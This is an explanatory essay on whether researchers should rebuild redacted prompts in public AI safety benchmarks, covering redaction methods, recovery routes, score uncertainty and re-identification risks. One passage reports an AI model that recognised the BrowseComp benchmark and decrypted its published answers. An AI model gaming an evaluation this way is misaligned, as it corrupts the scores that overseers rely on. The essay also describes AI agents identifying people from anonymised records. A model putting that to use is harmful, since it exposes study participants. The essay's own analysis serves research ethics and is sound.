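# Should researchers rebuild redacted prompts in public AI safety datasets?

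## How prompts are redacted and how they can be rebuilt

AI developers and outside researchers often test a language model by giving it a fixed list of harmful or sensitive requests, called prompts, and scoring its replies. The list and its scoring rule together make up a safety benchmark. Many benchmarks are public so that anyone can repeat a test or check a developer's claims. But some prompts are awkward to publish, such as a post in which a real person describes hurting themselves or a question about making a weapon. Publishers sometimes redact these prompts, deliberately removing or masking such content while publishing the rest of the dataset.

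Redacted datasets often keep clues to the missing text, such as a link to the web page where a prompt first appeared or the name of an older dataset that still contains it. Researchers who want the whole benchmark can try to rebuild it from these clues. Rebuilding, also known as de-redaction, means recovering redacted content from links, earlier datasets, archives or inference, rather than getting it from the publisher. The main argument for rebuilding is that researchers need to check other people's results, but it raises concerns about the privacy and consent of the people who wrote some of the prompts, and about the danger of the text itself.

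### What a safety benchmark contains

*SafetyPrompts*, a 2025 review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, counted 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Researchers built 112 of them purely to evaluate models. The smallest has 40 prompts, which its authors wrote, and the largest has 21.5 million, which a program generated from answers to a social survey.

A typical row in such a dataset has a prompt and a label, which might give the category of harm or the answer that a safe model should avoid. Many rows also have a source link, which is a web address, identifier or citation for the item's origin. Scores come later, when someone runs a model on the prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab, a group that studies AI measurement, describes the result of any evaluation as a response matrix, a table with one row for each AI system, one column for each test item, and cells that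 record how each system did on each item. A publisher can release the prompts or the matrix without the other, so a reader may know that a model failed item 14 without knowing what item 14 was.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tests whether a model becomes less safe when it can consult documents, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers picked Wikipedia articles covering 20 kinds of harm and had a Claude model write questions that each article could answer. The full version has 987 questions, and a more evenly balanced one has 346. Every question appears in four rows, one for each test condition: no documents, the article that contains the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. The rows are unusually detailed, with each including the question, a summary of the unsafe answer, the harm category, and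 the identifier and title of the source article.

Nothing in RAG-Safety-Bench is redacted, but it helps to explain why source links are so common. Wikipedia's licence lets people copy its text if they credit it, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser give a web address for every article. Source links also help anyone auditing a dataset. A publisher may therefore have had good reasons, some of them legal, to include the link beside a blanked-out prompt before anyone thought about redaction.

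### Ways of withholding a prompt

The lightest form of redaction is masking, in which the publisher replaces the text with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the row unchanged. Readers can still see that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing it was. Deleting the whole row hides more, because the only remaining sign may be a gap in the numbering or a total lower than the one in the accompanying paper.

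Some publishers release only identifiers, a common practice with social media data. The dataset lists post identifiers, and its users download the posts from the platform, a step researchers call rehydration. They can't download posts that have since been deleted, so the dataset shrinks over time.

Other publishers keep the text intact and restrict who can get it. Some gate the file, so users must request access or agree to terms before downloading it. Controlled access is stricter, with the file released only to approved users who accept stated conditions. With private test sets, the strictest option, the publisher keeps the prompts and runs the models itself, as the industry consortium MLCommons does with part of its AILuminate benchmark.

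Publishers who encrypt prompts often post the key next to the file. This is meant to keep out the automated crawlers that gather web text for training AI models, which mostly don't try to unlock files, while still letting people read the prompts. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommended this method and suggested a password-protected archive as a simple way to do it. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good benchmark design, also recommends it but warns that ordinary compression is too weak because some crawlers unpack files automatically. Decrypting such a file is not rebuilding in the sense used here, since the publisher has supplied the text.

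AI models, as well as people, can now use a published key to decrypt text. During a test on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the published answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* records small downward corrections to the model's BrowseComp scores, one of them from 86.81% to 86.57%, after the company flagged further answers that the model had reached by unintended means. Encryption with a published key therefore offers less protection than it did in 2023, when the threat was a crawler that collected text without decrypting it.

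### Why publishers withhold prompts

The most obvious reason to redact a prompt is that it could cause harm. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information, and a detailed question about a pathogen or an explosive can carry some of that information even without an answer. WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons, omits material judged too sensitive for this reason. Text about self-harm is dangerous in a different way, since it may hurt a vulnerable reader even if it conveys no new information.

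Privacy matters when a prompt comes from a private individual, such as a post copied from a support forum, rather than from a researcher who invented it. Such prompts are less common than one might expect. Röttger and colleagues found that people wrote around half of the 144 datasets by hand, but that these people were mostly the researchers themselves. Very few datasets consisted of natural conversations between users and models, and 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023 were entirely machine-generated.

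Law and licensing can also stop a publisher from copying material that anyone may view at its source. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that tests whether an AI moderator can apply changing rules to the same picture, with 2,000 test cases built from 265 images. They write that if the original terms forbid redistribution of the images, a release should contain the metadata, prompts and labels along with "reconstruction instructions that respect the source licenses". This is a fallback, as the team has made its dataset public. Withholding of this kind is the most favorable to rebuilding, because the publisher objects only to making copies and wants researchers to follow the instructions to see the pictures.

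Another reason to redact prompts is contamination, which happens when test items enter a model's training data. The model may then do well from memory, so its score no longer measures what it should. Many publishers guard against this with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters planted in the dataset. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any file that contains it. If a finished model produces the string, that is strong evidence that it memorised part of the dataset. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries only work if developers look for them and act on what they find. A publisher who doubts that they will may prefer to withhold some prompts.

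These reasons call for different precautions when rebuilding a prompt. If the concern is contamination, a researcher who restores a prompt and keeps it on a private machine does little harm, but posting it online is a problem. Looking up the original post may itself be an intrusion when the concern is privacy. Several reasons can apply to one prompt, as they usually do for a self-harm post from a forum.

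### How redacted text comes back

The most obvious way to rebuild a redacted prompt is to follow the source link. If the publisher copied the prompt word for word from a web page that still exists, the link leads to the exact text. The page usually also shows the author's username, the date, and the discussion around the post, which the publisher may never have included. If the author has edited the page since, the researcher gets a different text and may have no way to tell.

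Links to a source are much less useful for rebuilding a prompt that was based on the source but not copied from it. If someone masked the questions in RAG-Safety-Bench, the article titles would still reveal each question's subject, but not its wording, because a model wrote the questions and one article can support several. The neighbouring field would be a bigger leak because it contains a summary of the unsafe answer, which for most purposes is more dangerous than the question. Masking one field is a poor safeguard when the sensitive content is spread over several.

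Earlier datasets are probably the best place to look for redacted safety prompts, because benchmark builders borrow so heavily from each other. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. A dataset built from all or part of another is a derivative dataset, and a prompt redacted in one dataset may appear in plain text in its parent or in another derivative. Good record-keeping makes the search easier. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, pooled about 43,000 prompts from seven public sources and labeled each one with its source. Such labels help readers judge the data, but if the publisher later masked a prompt, a rebuilder could also use its label to find the original public file.

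Archives and old versions preserve text that a publisher has since removed. Of the 144 datasets in the SafetyPrompts review, 127 were on GitHub, a code-hosting site that by default keeps every earlier version of a file, even after the file is deleted. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a catalogue of item-level test results, lists the data for NESTER, a project on Python programming, as "recovered from deleted xlsx blobs", meaning spreadsheets that the project had deleted from its GitHub repository. The spreadsheets contained human ratings of model-written programs, and recovering them put nobody's safety or privacy at risk. The technique would work equally well on a file deleted to protect people.

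A reader who compares a redacted dataset with an earlier full release learns both the missing text and which prompts the publisher thought worth removing. Efforts to prevent contamination can conflict with redaction. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* asks the websites that host datasets to state whether hidden data was ever available in plain text, so that developers know which tests may be compromised. Someone trying to rebuild redacted prompts would also learn from this notice that an old copy exists.

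Model answers can reveal a question too, since models tend to repeat the request before they answer or refuse it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* listing, in the same Stanford catalogue, presented results on jailbreaks, which are rewordings designed to get a model past its safety training. The tests covered six models, 113 attack programs and 50 prompts from an earlier dataset called AdvBench. Because access to the original benchmark was restricted, the lab stored only an identifier for each question, and the page carried a notice that the question text was withheld. But the page still displayed sample responses, and the records behind them included the reworded request and a grading model's explanation that described it again. The page header also named AdvBench, so readers knew which older dataset to search.

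The lab had followed its rule about the question column, but the same content appeared in other columns that the rule did not cover. Its catalogue entry for Image2Struct, a test of turning images into code, describes a more thorough approach, in which both the inputs and the models' outputs are redacted in the exported files for the web-page part of the test.

The last method is to have a language model infer the prompt. It can propose a plausible one from a category label, a few surrounding words and a set of answers. If its training data included an unredacted copy, it may even reproduce the original from memory, which is the behaviour that canary strings are designed to detect. But a correct recollection and a fluent guess look alike, and researchers can't tell them apart without the original. If they fill in a benchmark with guesses, they have created a new benchmark.

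It is hard to say how often researchers rebuild redacted safety prompts. A narrow search of preprints posted since 2025 found no documented case of a team doing so from links, but people who fill in a dataset for private use have little reason to write a paper about it. The closest documented parallel is the Anthropic Interviewer dataset, which contains 1,250 interviews with professionals from which Anthropic had redacted some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that a model with web search could easily recover at least some of those details, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) has since examined all 1,250 transcripts.

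### Three activities that resemble rebuilding

Both of those studies tried to identify the people who had been interviewed. This is re-identification, which means linking a record without a name to the person who wrote it or whom it describes. Rebuilding a prompt means recovering its text. A researcher can do this without identifying anyone, for example by restoring a prompt that another researcher made up. But a link to a forum post leads to both the text and the username, so a researcher may learn who wrote the post without trying to.

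Researchers can replicate a study without the redacted text by writing new prompts of the same type, running the models on them, and checking whether the original finding holds. This can show that a result is robust, but not whether the published score was correct, because the prompts are different.

Leaking means passing on withheld text against the terms of one's legitimate access to it, as when an approved user posts a gated file. A rebuilder never had the publisher's copy and has usually promised nothing, so the ethics are less clear-cut. But if a rebuilder publishes the restored prompts, they may be just as available to everyone else as if an insider had leaked them.

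### An example with 1,000 prompts

A hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 prompts makes these cases easier to compare. Its publisher has released 880 prompts in full and redacted the other 120, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Prompts | Main reason for redaction | What the public row still shows | Most likely route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm posts | 60 | Privacy and hazard | Harm category and a link to the forum post | Source link |
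| Dangerous-capability prompts | 40 | Hazard | Harm category and the name of an earlier public dataset | Earlier dataset |
| Held-back test items | 20 | Contamination | Harm category only | Inference, which is unreliable |

Real people wrote the 60 self-harm posts, probably without knowing that their words would be used to test an AI system. Some of the links will be dead by now. The rest lead to pages that identify the author, at least by username, and often to the author's other posts.

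The 40 dangerous-capability prompts are already public elsewhere. Anyone who knows the field could probably find most of them in an afternoon, so the redaction does little to stop a determined reader. It does prevent the dataset from serving as a ready-made collection of prompts already picked out from several larger files and labelled as dangerous.

The publisher wrote the remaining 20 prompts and has never released them, so they can't be recovered from a link or an older copy. A model could guess at them, but nobody outside the publisher could tell how close the guesses were. A researcher who needs these prompts has to ask the publisher to share them or to run the test.

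## What reproducibility requires and what redaction costs

Some checks of a benchmark result require the full benchmark, but others don't. The main scientific argument for rebuilding, that nobody can check a result when part of the benchmark is missing, is therefore only partly right. It also depends on the rebuilt benchmark being the same as the original, which it often isn't.

### Which checks need the missing text

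Rerunning a test means giving a model the same prompts and scoring its replies by the same rule. Researchers do this to confirm a score a developer reported, or to add a newer model to the comparison. They need the exact text of every prompt, because a small change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer. Even with the exact text, the score may differ, because developers update the models behind their commercial services and most models vary their replies to the same prompt. A gap of a point or so between two runs therefore doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

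Checking the published analysis takes much less information. If the publisher of the hypothetical 1,000-prompt benchmark releases a file recording whether each model refused each prompt, anyone can recompute the refusal rates and error bars, or notice that a category was counted twice. The file can list an identifier for each prompt instead of its text. But a reader who suspects the grading was wrong can't check it with this file, because judging whether a reply was a refusal requires the reply and usually the prompt.

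Researchers can also test the same claim with new prompts. The US National Academies, in a 2019 report, call this replicability and keep the word reproducibility for getting the same results from the same data and code, though writers on AI use both words loosely. A replication needs only a good account of how the publisher chose the redacted text, including what counted as a self-harm prompt and what counted as a refusal. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, separate a benchmark's content (the prompts, answer keys and scoring procedure) from its design (the quality its authors want to measure and their evidence that the scores reflect it). In these terms, someone writing new prompts needs the design but not the old content.

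A failed replication is hard to interpret, however. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) describes an attempt by Liang and Fu to repeat ten Twitter experiments on freshly collected data. They could not reproduce the findings of six, mainly because of vague descriptions of the methods, inconsistent measurement and the lack of the original dataset. Similarly, if a researcher's new self-harm prompts produce a lower refusal rate than the published one, the published rate may be wrong or the new prompts may be harder. Without the original prompts, nobody can compare the two sets.

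### How far 120 missing prompts can move a score

Suppose a model refuses 836 of the 880 visible prompts in the hypothetical benchmark, or 95%. (The example counts refusal as the right response to every prompt, although a flat refusal is often a poor reply to a person in distress.) If the model answers all 120 hidden prompts, its refusal rate on the full benchmark is 836 out of 1,000, or 83.6%. If it refuses all 120, the rate is 956 out of 1,000, or 95.6%. The public results are consistent with any rate between these two. The width of this range always equals the hidden share of the benchmark, here 12 percentage points.

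The visible score is close to the top of that range because a model that refuses nearly all the visible prompts can do only slightly better on the hidden ones, but could do much worse. A reader who takes 95% as the full score could overestimate it by up to 11.4 points but underestimate it by at most 0.6.

Missing prompts can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a second model refuses 818 of the visible prompts (93%), 18 fewer than the first. It overtakes the first model on the full benchmark if it refuses at least 19 more hidden prompts than the first does. For instance, if the first model refuses 84 of the 120 hidden prompts and the second refuses 103, their totals are 920 and 921. But if the first model refuses at least 102 of the hidden prompts (85%), the second can at best tie. So anyone with good reason to think the leading model refuses that many can rule out a change of leader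 without reading the hidden prompts.

These worst cases matter because publishers don't redact at random. If they did, the 880 visible prompts would be a large, fair sample, and the model would probably refuse about 95% of the 120 hidden ones too. But in the example, 100 of the hidden prompts were redacted because they could hurt someone or because a real person wrote them in distress, and a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on those. Developers may train their models hardest on the most obviously dangerous requests, in which case the hidden refusal rate would be higher than the visible one. It could also be lower, because a rambling post by a person in trouble may look nothing like the blunt requests that researchers write, and a model may fail to detect the distress.

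Failures on the severe prompts also do the most damage, but a plain refusal rate counts every prompt equally. If a reader weights each hidden prompt five times as heavily as a visible one, the 120 hidden prompts carry 600 of the 1,480 available points, or about 41%, and the visible results alone are a poor guide to the total.

| Model | Visible refusals | Visible rate | Possible full rate, all prompts equal | Possible full rate, hidden prompts counting five times |
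|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 836 of 880 | 95.0% | 83.6% to 95.6% | 56.5% to 97.0% |
| Second | 818 of 880 | 93.0% | 81.8% to 93.8% | 55.3% to 95.8% |

The weight of five is arbitrary, but any weight above one widens the range. For a question about the hidden group alone, such as how often the model refuses real posts about self-harm, the public scores may place no limits on the answer.

Rebuilding some of the prompts would narrow the range. Recovering the 40 dangerous-capability prompts from their earlier dataset would cut it from 12 points to 8, counting all prompts equally. Recovering the 60 forum posts as well would cut it to 2. It can't go lower, because nobody outside the publisher can recover the 20 held-back items.

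### Whether a rebuilt dataset matches the original

Those figures are for a rebuilder who recovers every prompt accurately. That is a fair assumption for the 40 prompts from an earlier dataset, since a published file doesn't change by itself, although the publisher may have edited the prompts it borrowed. It is a much worse assumption for linked posts. The best evidence comes from Twitter (now X), whose rules for years barred researchers from sharing large collections of tweets but let them share the tweets' identifiers.

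Zubiaga measured how this affected datasets over time. Between February 2012 and May 2016 he collected 30 sets of tweets about events such as elections, storms and terrorist attacks, more than 147 million tweets in all. He gathered them as people posted, so he had copies of tweets that later disappeared. In May 2016 he downloaded everything he could from Twitter using only the identifiers, as anyone outside the project would have to, and compared the result with his original collection. Most people rebuilding a dataset can't make this comparison because they don't have the original.

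Zubiaga recovered 81.4% of the tweets. Older datasets had generally lost more, and a few had less than 70% left. He recovered only 80.0% of the distinct authors, which suggests that many tweets had disappeared along with whole accounts. He recovered more of the distinct words (86.5%) and links (89.8%), because people on Twitter repeat each other and a link lost in one tweet often remains in another.

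In statistical tests, he found that the wording of the recovered tweets was still largely representative of the full set, whatever the dataset's age. The information attached to the tweets was less reliable, partly because details such as an author's number of followers keep changing. The encouraging result for text may not carry over to a safety benchmark. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none, and losing a few hundred unusual tweets from a collection of several million about a hurricane would have little effect on the results, while losing even one prompt from a group of 60 matters.

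Harmful material also disappears faster than ordinary material. In *The End of the Rehydration Era*, Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues tried to rehydrate 12 datasets used to detect abusive language and 19 used to detect bots, which are accounts run by software. In the median abusive-language dataset, 69% of the content was still available, but the median for content that the datasets' creators had labelled harmful was only 54%. For bot datasets, the corresponding figures were 75% and 64%. In the worst case, a collection of accounts from a US midterm election, 87% of the human accounts survived but none of the bots did.

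These losses change a dataset's make-up as well as its size. In one hate-speech dataset that Assenmacher and colleagues rehydrated, 91% of the harmless tweets remained but only 54% of the hateful ones. At those rates, a dataset that started out half hateful would end up 37% hateful. A detector tested on the remaining tweets would face an easier or harder task than one tested on the original dataset, so its score would not be comparable with those originally reported.

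Self-harm posts on a forum probably disappear in a similar way, though nobody seems to have measured it. Moderators take down the most graphic posts, and some users delete their own, which a rebuilder may have reason to respect. If the 54% figure held for the 60 posts in the example, a rebuilder would recover about 32 of them. Adding those and the 40 prompts from the earlier dataset would shrink the range of possible scores from 12 points to 4.8. But the 28 posts still missing would probably include the most severe, so the rebuilder would still lack many of the prompts that mattered most.

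Access to the source can also become too expensive. Assenmacher and colleagues report that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced a limit of 10,000 tweets a month for $100. At that rate, rehydrating one abusive-language dataset of about 80,000 tweets would take eight months and cost $800, and Zubiaga's collection would take more than 1,200 years. Asking the datasets' creators was cheaper. The team contacted 14 creators of abusive-language datasets, and 11 replied within days with links and passwords. For three datasets that consisted only of identifiers, the creators either didn't answer or couldn't supply the missing tweets.

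BookCorpus is the best-known dataset that people rebuilt from its source after its makers stopped distributing it. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT introduced it in 2015 as a collection of 11,038 free books from Smashwords, a self-publishing site. It became standard training material for language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model. Toronto later stopped offering the file and told visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords, and several people wrote programs to do so.

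The copies differed from the original. One widely used replacement, BookCorpusOpen, has 17,868 books, about 60% more than the original's makers reported. In a 2021 paper on the original dataset's poor documentation, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent found that it held only 7,185 different books, because 2,930 of them appeared more than once. They also found at least 406 books that had been free when the Toronto team collected them but now cost money, so a later visitor couldn't have downloaded the same set without paying.

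BookCorpusOpen is larger than BookCorpus and may well be better for training a new model, but it is the wrong dataset for checking a claim about how BERT learned from BookCorpus. A careful recreation would have left out BookCorpus's duplicates, but BERT was trained on them. A rebuilt safety benchmark could differ from the original in the same way if someone corrected a typing error or dropped a repeated prompt that had counted towards the published score. It needs its own name and scores unless someone has compared it with the original item by item.

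### What outside reviewers learned from withheld material

Redaction can also bias the evidence, and readers of the public version can't tell. A recent example involves a company's risk report rather than a set of prompts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models, and Anthropic removed some material before publishing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report came out on 14 August and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as low, up from very low in February.

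METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the internal version of this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion about overall risk and still trusted the monitoring too much.

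This is good evidence that a redaction can hide something important, but one case can't show how often that happens. Jurkovic and colleagues call their own review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal report and didn't investigate independently. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The comparison with benchmarks is also limited, because Anthropic was deciding what to withhold from a report about itself, whereas the publisher of a benchmark often has no stake in which model scores well. But a developer that publishes a redacted benchmark and its own model's score on it is in much the same position as Anthropic.

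Redaction affected METR's other reviews that year to different degrees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, stated that apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. METR's November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

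The November redactions affected a number that many people cared about, Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the company's public report described a large speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace. The internal version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of what the company believed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low and added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

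METR read the withheld material with permission and told the public which conclusions depended on it, so nobody had to rebuild the material to find out. An outside reader with access to the 120 hidden prompts could do the same for a benchmark, reporting, for instance, that the leading model did much worse on them, without publishing any of the text. The value of such a statement depends on how much the reader saw and who could edit the result. Access can improve. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported a new arrangement in October that came too late for Jurkovic and colleagues. But access doesn't always settle the matter, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence in the November assessment could support more than one interpretation.

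### When publishing the prompts spoils the test

Publishing a dataset in full can also harm science, because models may train on the test prompts. Truong and colleagues give an example from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. It had apparently memorised the older problems or their solutions. A safety benchmark can fail in the same way if a model learns to refuse the listed prompts but still answers similar requests worded differently.

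Truong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. They draw partly on economic models of incentives. In one, a manager judges a worker on several measures but conceals how much each one counts. A cautious worker then spreads effort across all of them because they don't know which counts most. A developer who doesn't know which prompts are in a safety test likewise has a reason to make the model safer in general.

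Truong and colleagues' main precedent is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They argue that AI tests need even more secrecy. Students forget most of the questions, but testing a commercial model over the internet means sending every prompt to its developer, who may log it. Rerunning a test can therefore contaminate it, even if the researcher never publishes the prompts.

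The paper also acknowledges that private tests have drawbacks. A company that writes a secret test may sell services to the developers it ranks, and outsiders can't see whether the test favours those clients. Secret tests may also proliferate and give conflicting results. Publishing the design should help with both problems, but the paper is inconsistent about what the design includes. Its definition treats the scoring procedure as private, while a later passage lists scoring criteria among what should be published. This matters because someone checking a published analysis can do without the prompts, but can't recompute a total without knowing how the publisher calculated it.

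Withholding material also protects it only if it was secret to begin with. METR's HCAST, for example, is a set of tasks for measuring what AI agents can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that around 34% of these tasks have public solutions, which are almost certainly in the training data of leading models. Withholding those tasks now would not undo the models' exposure to the solutions.

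In the 1,000-prompt example, contamination is therefore a strong reason to withhold the 20 unpublished items but a weak reason to withhold the other 100. The 40 dangerous-capability prompts have been in a public dataset for some time, and the 60 forum posts have been on the open web, so developers may have collected both already. But they may not know which ones the publisher selected, and a researcher who rebuilds the 100 prompts and runs them through a commercial model could be giving its developer that list, along with the model's replies.

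## Finding the person behind a redacted text

The 60 self-harm posts in the hypothetical benchmark differ from the other redacted prompts because strangers wrote them about their own lives. Someone who restores a post may be able to find its author, even after deleting the username. Researchers have studied this problem for decades. Since late 2025 they have shown that AI agents (language models that can search the web and work through a task in many steps) can do most of the work of identifying an author for a few dollars per person.

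### How linkage works

Re-identification usually works by linkage. Someone starts with a record that has no name but includes details about a person, such as a job, a town and a date. These details are called quasi-identifiers because none of them identifies a person alone, but a combination can. The searcher then looks for an outside source that gives the same details with a name, such as a professional profile or a local news story. If exactly one person fits, the record is probably theirs, and the searcher learns whatever else it contains about them.

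A few details can be enough to identify an author because each one narrows the list of candidates. Suppose a forum has 100,000 members, and a post reveals that its author lives in a certain city (true of 1 member in 100), works as a nurse (1 in 50) and has twins (1 in 60). If these facts are unrelated, only about 1 person in 300,000 would fit all three by chance, and the forum has a third that many members. A member who fits all three is therefore probably the author.

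The best-known estimate of this kind dates from 2000, when the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that postal code, sex and date of birth single out about 87% of the US population. *AgentDoxx* cites it among the classic results. The figure is plausible because two sexes and 80 years of birthdays make 58,400 combinations, while the average US postal code has fewer than 10,000 residents. To identify someone from these details, a searcher still needs a list, such as an electoral roll, that gives the same details with a name.

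Two releases in 2006 brought the problem to wide attention. AOL published its users' search histories with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters identified one user from the searches. Netflix published customers' film ratings for a prize competition, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the ratings to public IMDb profiles. Their method gave extra weight to rarely rated films, allowed for small errors in scores and dates, and accepted the best match only if it was clearly better than the second best.

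Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated both attacks with AI agents. For Netflix, they drew 1,000 customers from the data, took a few of one customer's ratings, changed some scores by a star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. The agent had to find the matching record. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. The test was easier than a real attack because the right record was always among the 1,000.

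From the AOL data, the team picked 40 search histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and left out users who had searched for their own names. In 10 cases, an agent with web access named a person whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Since the team chose histories that looked traceable, the result doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL's users were identifiable.

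An agent may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables that had one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 77% of these tests, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. Telling the models to protect privacy cut the rates to 7%, 5% and zero, though they also did slightly worse at the task. A researcher who sends an agent to fetch redacted posts could therefore get names as well.

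### Searching for quoted posts

The wording of a post alone can identify it, since long sentences rarely appear twice on the web. In *Don’t quote me*, Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) examined 112 health papers from 2015 and 2016 that used Twitter data. They found that 81 of the papers quoted at least one tweet, and by searching for the quoted words, they identified at least one account holder in 68 of those 81.

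The paper's headline figure of 84% is the share of papers for which searching led to a participant, not the share of tweets. If a paper quotes ten tweets and each search has only a 17% chance of success, a searcher will find who posted at least one of them about 84% of the time. Only one of the 112 papers reported getting consent to disclose identifying information.

Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, ran a similar test on Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. He used three search services to look for the original messages behind phrases of more than ten words quoted in 22 research reports. He found at least one source for each of the three reports that quoted verbatim, and for 11 of the 19 where the researchers claimed to have reworded their quotations.

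The difference is clearer when counting messages instead of reports. Reagle's results add up to 38 of 41 verbatim messages found (93%), but only about 53 of 135 reworded ones (39%). Many of the rewordings that failed were very slight. One team had inserted a single adjective into a 20-word phrase, and several others had left in verbatim quotations that they meant to change. Reagle also found messages more easily when a report named the forum and the year. Two of the researchers he interviewed had tested their rewording against search engines, and he found none of their nine messages. A third had tested only with a general Google search, and Reagle found 12 of that researcher's 17 messages, partly by limiting his searches to Reddit.

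Reagle stopped after finding a message and didn't try to learn who wrote it. But a message comes with a username and usually a posting history, and someone trying to identify the author would start with those. For four of the reports, he also found messages that the posters had since deleted. Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit, often kept copies of deleted posts. His success rates depend on the search tools of 2020 and 2021, and search tools keep changing. In 2022, Reddit announced that its search would cover comments and no longer need an exact match.

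### The Anthropic Interviewer dispute

An AI agent can identify a speaker from the content of what they said, even if the exact words appear nowhere else. The best-documented example involves the Anthropic Interviewer dataset. Anthropic recruited 1,250 people, including 125 scientists, through crowdwork sites, and an AI system interviewed each of them for 10 to 15 minutes about how they used AI at work. The company published the transcripts on 4 December 2025 after redacting some details, such as names and publication titles. Anthropic (2025) stated that all participants had given informed consent to the research and to the public release of the transcripts.

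The redaction kept most of what the scientists had said about their work. The interviewer had asked each one to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail. A description like this is a strong quasi-identifier, because scientists often publish their projects under their own names.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, describes the attack in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. She first had a model pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model with web search then proposed matching publications and rated its confidence in each, over repeated runs. It gave its highest rating in seven cases. Li compared the transcripts with the publications and accepted six, a quarter of the 24 interviews and about 5% of all 125. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four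 minutes. Li had similar success by typing requests into ordinary chatbots, without writing code.

Linking an interview to a publication doesn't always identify the speaker. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates, although the speaker's account of their own role may narrow them down. Some of the six publications were theses or dissertations, which have only one author. Li rejected the seventh match because the project still seemed to be under review, but the model had already found earlier papers by mostly the same group. A transcript may become easy to link once the paper comes out, even if nobody can link it now.

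Being named could have hurt some of these people. Participants had admitted doubting their technical skills, and some had implicitly criticized colleagues. Li adds, more speculatively, that a few of the uses of AI they described might break an employer's or a journal's rules.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release with some examples. She asked the company to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again after explaining the risk to participants. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company then edited the dataset's description to say consent covered raw transcripts. Li reports that it had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.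 In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson repeated the point about consent and added that Anthropic follows rigorous procedures in research where participants expect anonymity.

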